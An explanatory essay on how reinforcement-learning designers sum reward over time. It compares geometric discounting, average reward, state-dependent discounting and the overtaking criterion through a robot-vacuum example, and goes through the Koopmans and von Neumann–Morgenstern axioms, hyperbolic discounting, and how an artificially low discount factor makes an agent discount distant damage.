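# Discounting, average reward and overtaking: what each way of summing reward over time commits a designer to

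## What does it mean to add up reward over time?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that scores what just happened, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher rewards. Its designer needs a way to judge the whole sequence of rewards. Adding them up works for a short game, but the sum may not be finite if the task never ends, so researchers have proposed several other rules. These rules rank possible futures differently, sometimes drastically.

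A robot vacuum cleaner that runs in a house for years is an example of an *agent*, something that acts. Its *state* is its situation at a given moment, which includes its position, its battery charge and where the dirt lies. At each time step it takes an *action*, such as driving forward or returning to the dock. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each state, for instance "clean until the battery falls to 20%, then dock". After each action it receives a *reward*, a single number, such as one point per gram of dust collected. The *reward stream* is the sequence of these rewards, which may never end.

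A reward of one point per gram is a *Markov reward*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. If the owner wanted to give extra points whenever the robot cleaned the kitchen before the bedroom, the reward would also depend on earlier history, and it would no longer be Markov unless the state recorded which room the robot cleaned first.

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) separates the task from the environment. For example, two agents in the same office have different rewards if one has the goal of reaching the kitchen and the other the conference room. The paper rightly treats the rule for weighting later rewards as part of the task, along with the reward function.

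### When the plain sum has no answer

If the robot's job ends after 200 steps, its owner can add up the grams it collects, and a run that collects 90 grams is better than one that collects 80. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) therefore treats any further weighting as optional for finite tasks.

If the job goes on forever, a policy that collects one gram per step has running totals of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a policy that collects two grams per step has running totals of 2, 4, 6 and so on. Both totals grow without limit, so both sums are infinite. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, hold that two infinite totals cannot be compared. So even in a case this simple, the owner cannot use the plain sum to conclude that two grams per step is better than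 one.

Some reward streams have no total, not even an infinite one. For example, the running totals of 1, −1, 1, −1, … alternate between 1 and 0 forever. An endless sum can settle on a finite number only if the rewards shrink towards zero, and a robot that keeps doing useful work will not produce rewards like that.

*Demystifying Discounting*, a guest lecture by Naik (2024), starts from the goal of maximising total reward over an endless stream. It presents discounting and averaging as two ways of making that goal precise, though there are at least two others.

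### Four aggregation rules

An *aggregation rule* ranks reward streams. A stream is a sequence $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, where $r_0$ is the reward at the first step. When outcomes depend on chance, the rules below use expected values, which are averages over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

*Geometric discounting* is the most popular rule in reinforcement learning. The designer picks a *discount factor* γ, a constant from 0 up to but not including 1, and multiplies a reward's weight by γ for each step of delay:

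$$V_\gamma(r) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

If no reward exceeds some number M in size, the sum cannot exceed M/(1−γ), so every stream has a finite value and any two streams can be compared. The quantity 1/(1−γ), called the *effective horizon*, roughly measures how far ahead the sum reaches. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, where the first 10 steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999. Dewanto and Gallagher set aside other weightings by delay, such as the hyperbolic 1/(1+κt) for a positive constant κ, because they lack the convenient algebra of geometric weighting.

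Designers usually compute how good each state is by starting from a guess and making repeated sweeps, each of which replaces every state's value with the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this operation is a contraction when γ is below 1, meaning that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Guaranteeing a tenfold cut in the error takes 22 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 2,300 at γ = 0.999. A designer in a hurry therefore has a reason to pick a small γ regardless of what they want from the robot.

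*Average reward*, also called the *gain*, is the long-run mean reward per step:

$$g(r) = \liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

The symbol "lim inf" is the lower limit, the lowest value that the running average keeps coming arbitrarily close to. For most streams met in practice, the running average settles, and the lower limit is the ordinary limit. But some averages never settle. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) describes an agent with one state and two actions, one giving a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1, so its average reward is the frequency of the rewarded action. Suppose it takes the rewarded action once, the other action twice, the rewarded action four times, the other eight times, and keeps doubling the length of each block. The average is 1/3 after 3 steps, 5/7 after 7, 1/3 again after 15, and 21/31 after 31. It swings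 between 1/3 and roughly 2/3 forever, so the lower limit is 1/3, a cautious reading, and the upper limit is 2/3.

Grand-Clément and colleagues work mainly with the upper limit. They also point out that all the usual definitions agree when the policy is *stationary*, meaning that its choices depend on the current state and never on the date. This result doesn't cover the doubling agent, whose policy isn't stationary because it has to keep count.

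*State-dependent discounting* lets the factor vary with the state, the action, or the transition from one state to the next. White's formula multiplies each reward by the product of all the factors that came before it:

$$V(r) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\prod_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma(s_k,a_k,s_{k+1})\Big)\, r_t$$

Here $s_k$ and $a_k$ are the state and action at step k, and the first reward always has weight 1. Suppose the factor is 0.99 on ordinary floor and 0.5 when the robot crosses the top of the stairs. If it crosses on its second move, the first four rewards get weights of 1, 0.99, 0.495 and about 0.49. The crossing halves the weight of every later reward. A factor of 0 gives every later reward zero weight, and White uses this to mark the end of an episode without adding a terminal state to the environment. If every factor is the same constant, the formula reduces to geometric discounting.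 *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also lets the factors change over time.

The *overtaking criterion* assigns no value to a single stream. It compares two streams directly, through their running totals:

$$r \succsim r' \iff \liminf_{T\to\infty} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (r_t - r'_t) \ge 0$$

The sign $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". One stream is at least as good as another if its running total is eventually never lower, except by an amount that shrinks to zero. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2017) uses this version. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly stricter one, in which the running total must be at least as large at every step from some point onward.

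The two versions disagree only when the gap between the running totals shrinks towards zero. For example, the stream 1, 0, 0, 0, … has a running total of 1 throughout, while the running total of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … approaches 1 but never reaches it. Jonsson's version ranks the two streams as equally good because the gap vanishes in the limit, whereas the stricter version ranks the first stream higher.

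### Three streams and three winners

Suppose the robot's owner has to choose among three policies.

Under policy A, the robot sucks up a pile of gravel by the front door. This earns 15 points immediately but burns out the motor, so the robot earns nothing afterward. Under policy B, it cleans steadily and earns 1 point per step forever. Under policy C, it spends its first 100 steps mapping the house, which earns nothing, then cleans more efficiently and earns 1.2 points per step forever.

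Stream A is worth 15 under any discount factor γ, because its only reward comes immediately. Stream B is worth 1/(1−γ). Stream C is worth 1.2γ¹⁰⁰/(1−γ), where the factor γ¹⁰⁰ accounts for the 100-step delay before its rewards begin.

| Rule | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 15 | 10 | 0.0003 | A |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 15 | 100 | 44 | B |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 15 | 1,000 | 1,086 | C |
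| Average reward | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | C |
| State-dependent: 1 while mapping, 0.99 otherwise | 15 | 100 | 120 | C |

B passes A when 1/(1−γ) exceeds 15, which happens once γ is above 14/15, or about 0.933. C passes B when 1.2 × γ¹⁰⁰ exceeds 1, which happens once γ is above about 0.9982. The second threshold may surprise people who think of 0.99 as a patient setting. The mapping in C takes only 100 steps and brings a 20% improvement that lasts forever, but C has a larger discounted sum than B only when the effective horizon is longer than about 550 steps.

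The overtaking criterion also ranks C first. After n steps, B's running total is n, and C's, once the mapping is over, is 1.2 × (n − 100). The totals are equal at 600 steps, and C leads from then on. Both pass A much earlier, B at step 16 and C at step 113.

The state-dependent row uses the same factor of 0.99 for every cleaning step as the row in which B wins. The only difference is that the owner has chosen not to count time spent mapping as delay. Each of the 100 mapping steps therefore has a factor of 1, so mapping doesn't reduce the weight of C's later rewards, and C is worth 120 against B's 100.

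The rewards are the same in all five rows: 15 for gravel, 1 for a step of ordinary cleaning, and 1.2 for a step of efficient cleaning. The preference for a wrecked motor over years of clean floors comes from setting γ = 0.9, and nothing in the reward function favours it. A *commitment* here is a ranking of reward streams that comes from the aggregation rule rather than the reward function.

The owner could have added a penalty for burning out the motor, but how large it must be depends on the rule for adding up reward. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of a little over 5 points, applied at the same moment as the gravel, is enough to put B ahead of A. At γ = 0.8, B is worth only 5, and the penalty has to be more than 10. The owner therefore has to know what the rule commits them to before they can set the penalty.

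A designer who raises γ to make an agent more patient can reverse its choice and then, by raising γ further, reverse it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives two small examples. In one, the choice reverses only once, as expected. The left branch gives a reward of 10 at once, and the right branch leads to a distant reward of 200. The agent goes left at γ = 0.4, where the distant reward is worth about 5, and right at γ = 0.5, where it is worth 12.5. In the other example, the choice reverses twice. The left branch again gives 10 at once, but the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a value of 50γ − 50γ². A very short-sighted agent goes left because it gives the 50 little weight. An agent with γ between about 0.28 and 0.72 goes right. A more far-sighted agent goes left again because it gives the loss almost as much weight as the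 gain.

This matters because designers often set γ without asking what they want. The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but reports that people working with large neural networks lower it because training is then noticeably more stable, even when the objective includes no discounting. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) notes that nobody had established that a fixed discount factor suits general-purpose use, such as modelling human preferences. The robotics textbook seems right that the discount factor is part of the objective, so designers who change it to speed up training also change what they are asking for.

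### Axioms, and what it means to represent a preference

Worked examples can show that two rules disagree, but not everything that a rule commits a designer to, because there are infinitely many pairs of streams. To work out those commitments, theorists start with a *preference*, which is a ranking of things by whether one is at least as good as another, and ask what properties the ranking must have for a given formula to match it.

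An *axiom* on preferences is a condition on the ranking, stated without any formula. *Monotonicity*, for example, requires that raising the reward at one step and lowering none makes a stream strictly better. A reader can judge whether this is reasonable without knowing about discount factors, and then check each rule against it. Geometric discounting with γ above 0 satisfies monotonicity, but average reward doesn't, because one extra gram on one day leaves the long-run mean unchanged.

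A formula V *represents* a preference when, for every pair of streams u and v, u is at least as good as v exactly when V(u) ≥ V(v). A designer whose ranking has such a formula can give it to the machine without losing any of the ranking. Many formulas can represent the same ranking. If the discounted sum represents it, so do half the discounted sum and the cube of the discounted sum, because halving and cubing preserve the order. Some rankings have no such formula. The overtaking criterion, for example, leaves some pairs of streams unranked, but a single score for each stream would rank every pair.

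The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* breaks this kind of argument into steps: impose axioms on a preference ranking, argue that rationality requires them, and prove that any ranking which satisfies them matches a formula. The proof can be checked, so people argue instead about whether rationality requires the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* record a further objection, that a formula can fit someone's preferences without describing what they believe or desire. Similarly, a robot could rank reward streams exactly as a discounted sum would without computing one.

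The best-known theorem of this type, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns choice under risk. The options are *lotteries*, such as a 50% chance of stream A and a 50% chance of stream B. Bowling and colleagues state the four expected-utility axioms roughly as follows.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is allowed, having no view is not.
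- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both L and M never changes which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M and M at least as good as N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

The theorem is that a preference over lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, its *utility*, such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. In *VNM Theorem*, abramdemski takes this to mean that rational choice is doing best in the average case.

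For finitely many outcomes, the idea of the proof is to compare each outcome with gambles between the best outcome and the worst. By continuity, each outcome is exactly as good as some gamble that yields the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. We call that p the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. This turns the lottery into a single gamble between the best outcome and the worst, where the probability of the best is the expected value of the p's. A higher chance of the best is better, so the better lottery is the one with higher expected utility.

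Suppose the owner's utility is the discounted sum at γ = 0.999, which is 1,086 for stream C, 1,000 for B and 15 for A. Then getting B for certain is as good as a gamble with about a 92% chance of C and an 8% chance of A, because (1,000 − 15)/(1,086 − 15) is about 0.92. If the owner cubed all three values, the streams would keep their order, but the break-even chance of C would fall to about 78%, so the ranking of some gambles would change. This makes utility much less flexible than an ordering. Pitis notes in his version of the theorem that two utilities represent the same preference over lotteries only if one is a *positive affine transformation* of the other, which means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

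Not everyone accepts the axioms. Bowling and colleagues mention that some goods, such as justice and mercy, may be incomparable, which would violate completeness, and that independence made early readers doubt the whole theory. They connect independence with risk aversion. An owner who turns down a fair gamble on points can still satisfy independence if their utility flattens out as points accumulate, but not if they care about the worst case in a way that no utility of outcomes can capture.

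The lotteries can also be defined over different objects. Bowling and colleagues use finite histories of observations and actions. Pitis uses pairs of a starting state and a policy, which leave later chance events unresolved, and he argues that this avoids having to judge a run by its luck.

None of the four axioms involves time, whatever the lotteries are over. An owner satisfies all four by maximising expected discounted reward, whether γ is 0.9 or 0.999, or by maximising expected average reward. The gravel-eating robot is rational by this standard. We need further axioms about delay to rule it out, or to single out any one way of weighting the future.

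## What does a constant discount factor commit a designer to?

In geometric discounting, a single number, γ, determines how much less a reward counts when it is delayed. A designer who sets γ = 0.99 for the robot vacuum has decided how much a short wait matters tonight, next month and in ten years. Some of the resulting commitments follow from the formula by simple arithmetic, and economists found the others by working backward to the axioms behind it.

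### What the formula fixes

At γ = 0.99, one point now is worth as much to the robot as 1/0.99, or about 1.01, points one step later. The exchange rate is the same between steps 5,000 and 5,001, so the robot is impatient at a constant rate. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, describe the economists' version, in which a function u turns each period's consumption into a number and a person maximises the discounted sum of those numbers. The rate at which this person would trade consumption between two neighbouring dates depends only on what they consume on those dates.

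A discounted sum leaves no room for variety or habit. It doesn't favour a steady stream of rewards over an erratic one, beyond what each reward contributes by itself. As Becker and Boyd recount, the economist John Hicks objected in 1965 that consumption at one time affects the worth of consumption at neighbouring times. What someone would give up today for a good dinner on Friday should depend on what they plan to eat on Thursday and Saturday. A designer can get partly around this by recording history in the state, so that the robot earns fewer points for cleaning the kitchen if it already did so an hour ago. The reward function then accounts for variety, but the sum still counts each reward separately.

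Discounting also caps the importance of the distant future. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, then everything from step n onward adds at most

$$\gamma^n R_{\max} + \gamma^{n+1} R_{\max} + \cdots = \frac{\gamma^n R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 point per step, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds at most 0.0043 points to the discounted total. If the robot can gain 0.01 points now through an action that jams its wheels forever at step 1,000, the gain outweighs the loss. The designer could add a penalty for the jam, but a penalty at step 1,000 has to be about 23,000 points to count as much as 1 point now.

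### Half-lives and the length of a step

A designer can also use the *half-life*, the number of steps of delay that halves a reward's weight. It equals ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which is roughly 0.69 times the effective horizon when γ is close to 1.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Share of weight in the first 100 steps | Most that everything after 1,000 steps can add, if rewards are at most 1 |
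|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | over 99.99% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 63% | 0.0043 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 9.5% | 368 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 1% | 9,048 |

These are all counts of steps, so their equivalents in seconds depend on how often the robot acts. If it acts ten times a second, a factor of 0.99 per step is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, per second. An engineer who upgrades the robot from one decision per second to ten and leaves γ at 0.99 cuts the half-life from 69 seconds to about 7. To keep the half-life at 69 seconds, the engineer has to raise γ to the tenth root of 0.99, which is about 0.999. A discount factor copied from another project gives the same half-life in seconds only if the step length is also the same.

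Small changes in γ also matter more than they appear to. Raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of receiving one point per step forever from 100 to about 111. The weight on a reward ten steps away grows by only 1%, but the weight on a reward 1,000 steps away becomes 2.7 times as large.

### Koopmans's axioms

In 1960, the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived discounting from axioms. According to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, he borrowed von Neumann and Morgenstern's method but applied it to preferences over endless streams of consumption instead of lotteries. His five axioms are roughly as follows.

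- Continuity: a slight change to a stream doesn't drastically change its value.
- Sensitivity: some change to the first outcome alone changes the value of the stream.
- Separability: which of two first outcomes is better doesn't depend on what follows, and which of two continuations is better doesn't depend on the first outcome they share.
- Stationarity: putting the same first outcome in front of two streams never changes their ranking.
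- Best and worst streams: some stream is at least as good as every other, and some stream is at least as bad.

Stationarity is the most debatable of these. It implies that someone who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two apples in 31 days.

HET Website presents these five axioms as leading to the discounted sum, but they don't get that far by themselves. The abstract of Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, claims something more modest, that the axioms imply impatience "at least for certain broad classes of programs". What they give in general is a *recursive* formula:

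$$V(x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = W\big(u(x_0),\; V(x_1, x_2, \dots)\big)$$

Here u scores the first outcome, V is the value of a stream, and W combines the first outcome's score with the value of the rest of the stream.

Becker and Boyd give a short proof. By separability, if two first outcomes are equally good before one continuation, they are equally good before every continuation, so a single score u is all we need to know about the first outcome. By stationarity, two continuations of equal value remain equally good when the same outcome precedes both, so the value V is all we need to know about the rest.

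The discounted sum is the special case W = u + γV. Becker and Boyd discuss another, which they credit to Epstein and Hynes, that amounts to W = (V − 1)e⁻ᵘ. Its values are negative, and values closer to zero are better. Suppose the robot can open with a score of 1 and then 0, or with 0 and then 1.5. If it scores 1 on every later step, this rule ranks "1 then 0" higher, at −0.95 against −1.35. If it scores only 0.1 on every later step, the rule ranks "0 then 1.5" higher, at −3.34 against −4.23. The robot is therefore more impatient when its later scores are higher. No discounted sum can produce this switch, because "0 then 1.5" has the higher sum whenever 1.5γ exceeds 1, whatever scores follow.

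Koopmans needed a further axiom to rule out such cases. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden (2009) call it "Independent Present" in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*. It requires that if two streams differ only in their first two steps, their ranking must not depend on the continuation they share. This is the ban on complementarity that Hicks objected to.

Asheim and colleagues think the weak point in the case for discounting, at least when the steps are generations of people, is the assumption that allows rewards at different steps to be added. They propose that a sacrifice by the present generation can't make things worse if it benefits every later generation equally and still leaves the present generation better off than all of them. Discounting violates this. At γ = 0.9, a stream of 10 followed by 1 forever is worth 19, but giving up 5 now to raise every later reward to 1.4 lowers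 the value to 17.6. A robot's owner may not care about fairness between time steps, but should know that adding discounted rewards requires this assumption, which is separate from stationarity.

### Why the weights are geometric

*Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) gives a full three-stage proof that the extra axiom and stationarity, along with some technical conditions, lead to the discounted sum.

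The first stage shows that the value of a stream is a sum. Independent Present makes trade-offs between steps 0 and 1 independent of everything later. Stationarity lets us put the same outcomes in front of two streams without changing which is preferred, so trade-offs between steps 1 and 2, steps 2 and 3, and so on are also independent of all other steps. Because these pairs overlap, a theorem by the economist William Gorman implies that trade-offs within any set of steps are independent of the other steps. The value is therefore a sum of separate scores, $f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots$, with a final term for a constant tail.

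Stationarity then determines how the scores are related. When two streams share a first outcome, its term cancels, so we rank their continuations by $f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + \cdots$. By stationarity, this must give the same ranking as $f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + \cdots$. Two such sums can give the same ranking only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. So $f_1$ is γ times $f_0$ for some positive γ, $f_2$ is γ times $f_1$, and so on with the same γ at every step. The weights are therefore 1, γ, γ² and so on.

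If the weights don't shrink by a constant factor, delaying two reward streams equally can reverse their ranking. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.5 on steps 0, 1 and 2, a reward of 1.2 at step 1 is worth 1.08, which is better than a reward of 1 at step 0. If we put a zero in front of both streams, the 1.2 moves to step 2 and is worth 0.6, while the 1 moves to step 1 and is worth 0.9.

The last stage shows that γ is below 1. Let u be the score of getting an outcome once, and R the value of getting it forever. Getting it forever is the same as getting it once and then forever from the next step on, so R = u + γR. If γ were 1, u would have to be 0 for every outcome, so no outcome would matter, which contradicts sensitivity. For any other γ, R = u/(1−γ).

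If γ were above 1, the denominator 1 − γ would be negative, so repeating a better outcome forever would be worth less. Suppose γ = 2, with scores of 2 for cake and 1 for bread. Cake forever is worth −2 and bread forever is worth −1. Yet one day of cake followed by bread forever is worth 0, and two days of cake followed by bread forever is worth 2. Each extra day of cake is an improvement, but cake every day is worse than bread every day, which monotonicity rules out.

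So impatience comes from the requirement that endless streams have a sensible ranking. HET Website offers the more intuitive reason that two streams differ less once they share a first step, so a difference must matter less when it comes later. But this is circular, since a shared first step could leave the difference as large as it was. In a related axiom for lotteries over finite histories, Bowling and colleagues assume that adding the same experience before two options multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, which they allow to be exactly 1.

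Bleichrodt and colleagues fix a flaw in Koopmans's analysis. He wanted to rank every possible stream, and they show that this forces u to be bounded, even without his axiom about best and worst streams. They instead rank only streams whose remote future hardly affects the comparison. The difference rarely matters in reinforcement learning, where designers usually keep rewards within limits. But if the reward grows by 2% per step, the discounted sum is finite only when γ is below 1/1.02, or about 0.98. At γ = 0.99 the sum is infinite, so it can't rank two streams that both grow this way.

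### Keeping to a plan

Suppose someone offers the robot's owner a choice between $100 in 100 days and $110 in 101 days. The owner might well choose the $110, since one more day hardly matters after a hundred. But when day 100 arrives, the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and the same owner may take the $100.

An owner who does this lacks *dynamic consistency*, which means ranking tomorrow's plans the same way today as tomorrow. Geometric discounting has this property. On either date, the $110 is better exactly when 110γ exceeds 100, so the daily γ must be above about 0.909.

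Stationarity is a condition on a single ranking made today, whereas dynamic consistency compares rankings made on different days. Asheim and colleagues note that stationarity leads to dynamic consistency if the ranking is also *time invariant*, meaning that the owner applies the same rule each day with the clock reset to zero. An owner who never resets the clock can be dynamically consistent without stationarity. If the weights are attached to calendar dates, say 1/(1+0.2t) with t always counted from 1 January, the two payments keep the same weights as their dates approach, and the owner has no reason to switch.

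Most agents do reset the clock, because they weight a reward by how far away it is now. Only geometric weights keep such an agent from reversing its choices. This property is called time consistency, and Becker and Boyd trace the idea to the economist Robert Strotz, writing in 1955. To see why the weights must be geometric, let w(d) be the weight of a reward d steps away, and suppose the agent is choosing between a reward of a at delay d and a reward of b one step later. Today it prefers the later reward if b·w(d+1) exceeds a·w(d), which means that w(d+1)/w(d) exceeds a/b. After d steps, it prefers the later reward if w(1)/w(0) exceeds a/b. If these two ratios differ, we can choose rewards for which a/b lies between them, and the agent will reverse its choice. To prevent this for all rewards, the ratio must be the same at every delay. If we call that ratio γ and set w(0) to 1, the weights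 are 1, γ, γ², and so on.

When an action's outcome depends on chance, Pitis requires an agent's ranking of plans to stay the same from before it acts to just after, but not once it has seen the outcome. A robot that plans to clean the hall and then finds the door shut can change its plan without being inconsistent.

### Hyperbolic discounting

People's choices often violate the discounted-sum model. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviews three decades of research on these choices and describes several patterns that contradict the model's predictions. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, violations of stationarity in particular led economists to consider alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting.

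A simple hyperbolic rule gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1+κt). At κ = 0.2, the owner values $100 in 100 days at $4.76 and $110 in 101 days at $5.19, and so plans to wait. On day 100, the owner values the $100 at $100 and the $110 at only $91.67, and so takes the $100. The owner's preference switches five days before the first payment, when the two options have equal value.

A well-known defence of hyperbolic weights starts from a *hazard rate*, the chance per step that something ends the run before the reward arrives. If the robot has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, a reward t steps away has a 0.99ᵗ chance of arriving, which is geometric discounting at γ = 0.99. If the owner doesn't know the hazard rate, averaging over the possible rates gives weights that fall quickly at first and then more slowly. When the owner's beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution,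 the average is exactly 1/(1+κt). Fedus and colleagues brought this defence into reinforcement learning in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). They trained agents that learned values for many discount factors at once and combined those values to approximate the hyperbolic weights.

This defence justifies the weights but not the reversals. Suppose the hazard rate is either 10% or 1% per step, with equal probability. At the start, the chance of surviving one more step is 94.5%. A robot that has survived 50 steps almost certainly has the lower rate, so its chance of surviving the next step is about 98.9%. This chance equals the ratio of the weight for step 51 to the weight for step 50 in the original plan, so a robot that learns from its survival keeps to that plan.

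The same is true of the money example. If the hazard is that the payer disappears, an owner with κ = 0.2 who sees the payer still around on day 100 should lower κ to 0.2/21, or about 0.0095. The $110 is then worth about $109, and the owner waits for it. An owner who reverses is resetting κ to 0.2 each day and ignoring the evidence that the payer has stayed around.

### Discounting and risk

Koopmans's streams involve no chance events. Pitis, following the operations researcher Matthew Sobel, points out that most axiomatic arguments for discounting assume that outcomes are certain. Sobel's 2013 result covers random streams, in which the outcome at each step is a list of numbers that depends on chance.

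Sobel's four axioms require the ranking to be complete and transitive, to be continuous, not to rank everything equally, and to satisfy a non-standard condition called decomposition. The result depends mostly on decomposition. From these axioms he derived unique discount factors, such that ranking random streams amounts to ranking their random present values. He then added the assumption that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents the ranking, and concluded that this utility must be *risk neutral*. Under it, an even chance of a present value of 200 or nothing is as good as a certain present value of 100.

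In 2024, Alexander and Sobel narrowed this conclusion in *Preferences, Risk Neutrality and Risk-Sensitive Mdps*. They show that the utility can be linear, and hence risk neutral, if and only if the converse of decomposition also holds. Without the converse, a designer can accept the four axioms and discount while still being averse to risk in the total. Risk neutrality therefore seems to require a stronger set of axioms than discounting does.

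However, caution about the total can make the robot's best action depend on how much it has already collected, which standard discounted reinforcement learning lets it ignore. Suppose the owner's utility is the square root of the total present value, and the robot can take either 45 points for certain or an even chance of 100 points or nothing. With no points so far, the certain 45 is better, since its utility is 6.7 and the gamble's expected utility is 5. With 1,000 points already collected, the gamble is slightly better, with an expected utility of 32.39 against 32.33.

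Stationarity also affects attitudes to risk. Bastianello and Faro (2019), in *Choquet expected utility across time without lotteries*, show that a strong version of stationarity characterises discounted expected utility when the probabilities aren't given in advance. They use a weaker version for people who value hedging, or combining uncertain prospects so that one does well when another does badly.

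### Consistency without impatience

A designer has good reason to want dynamic consistency. A robot that always plans to map the house tomorrow, but prefers to clean when the day comes, will never make the map. Consistency also makes planning easier, because the robot can work out the best action at each step assuming it will follow through later.

But consistency only requires the ratio between successive weights to be constant, not below 1. On a task that ends after 200 steps, a robot with γ = 1 never reverses a plan and has no impatience. On an endless task, Koopmans's axioms do require γ to be below 1, but 0.9 and 0.999999 satisfy them equally well, so a designer can't use the axioms to justify picking 0.99.

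A designer has to justify a particular γ from the task. Frederick and colleagues distinguish time preference itself from other reasons to give the future less weight, such as uncertainty about whether it will arrive. A known hazard rate is a good reason of this kind, and it also determines the value of γ. For example, a 1% chance of breakdown per step gives γ = 0.99. But the designer should count the hazard only once. If the simulator that trains the robot already includes a 1% chance of breakdown per step and the designer also sets γ = 0.99, the combined factor is about 0.98, which shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

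## When does discounting make an agent more impatient than its designer meant?

When designers pick γ = 0.99 because training works better that way, the impatience comes with it.

Dewanto and Gallagher separate discounting that comes from the task, through interest rates or known breakdown rates, from discounting that belongs to the algorithm. They call the discount factor *artificial* when the task has no such rates. The usual discount factors would be strange as real rates anyway. If a step is a day, γ = 0.99 amounts to an interest rate of about 1% a day, or roughly 3,800% a year.

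### What the usual reasons are about

Discounting keeps infinite sums of reward finite and makes the repeated sweeps that compute values converge, but these reasons for using it apply equally to a robot that dusts shelves and one that watches for gas leaks.

Discounting also reduces the noise in the summed reward. If each reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the discounted sum has a standard deviation of 1/√(1−γ²), which is about 2.3 at γ = 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 22 at 0.999. An agent that learns from sampled runs therefore needs roughly 95 times as many runs at 0.999 as at 0.9 to detect that one action is worth a point more than another.

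Scarce data are another reason to use a low γ. A robot that has spent an hour in a house has only a rough idea of where its actions lead, and its errors build up the further ahead it predicts. A low γ keeps it from acting on its worst predictions. This is a form of *regularisation*, which means deliberately restricting what a program learns so that it doesn't fit chance patterns in a small sample. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a 2008 result by Petrik and Scherrer on tasks where rewards are rare. In these tasks, a lower γ probably improves performance because it reduces the error in the estimated values by more than it distorts the objective.

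These are good reasons, and a designer with little data may be right to act on them, but none of them is about what the designer values. More data or a better algorithm would weaken all of them except finiteness, which any γ below 1 guarantees.

A designer may choose a low γ because the algorithm learns poorly with a high one, whatever the designer's goals are. Naik gives an example. If the average reward is 1 point per step, every state's discounted value contains the constant 1/(1−γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The states' values may differ by only a few points, so the agent has to learn small differences on top of a large constant. Naik's remedy is to estimate the average reward and subtract it from each reward before learning. When he tried this with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, large discount factors no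 longer made learning unstable on three test problems, which removed a reason for choosing a low γ.

A designer who wants the computational benefits of discounting without the impatience might look for a discount factor γ just high enough to leave the best policy unchanged. Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning on a small navigation task and found that this threshold was about 0.83. The agent settled on a policy with a worse long-run average when γ was lower, and learned more slowly when it was higher. But the threshold differs even between versions of the same task, and it is hard to compute even for someone who knows all the environment's rules.

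### A loss of 10,000 that weighs less than 1

Suppose the robot vacuum also mops. If it uses too much water, it lifts dirt faster and immediately earns 1 extra point, but 1,000 steps later the damp ruins a floorboard and it loses 10,000 points.

At γ = 0.99, the loss has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043, so it counts as 0.43 points and the robot floods the floor. At γ = 0.999, the same loss counts as about 3,700 points, and the robot mops properly. The robot's choice changes at a γ of about 0.9908.

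The designer in this example made no mistake in the reward function. They foresaw the damage and set its penalty at 10,000 times the benefit. A safety reviewer reading the reward function would see the full, undiscounted penalty.

Raising γ makes an agent more patient, but the agent will still give little weight to losses that are far enough away. For any γ below 1, a loss of 10,000 points counts for less than an immediate loss of 1 point once its delay exceeds ln(10,000)/ln(1/γ) steps.

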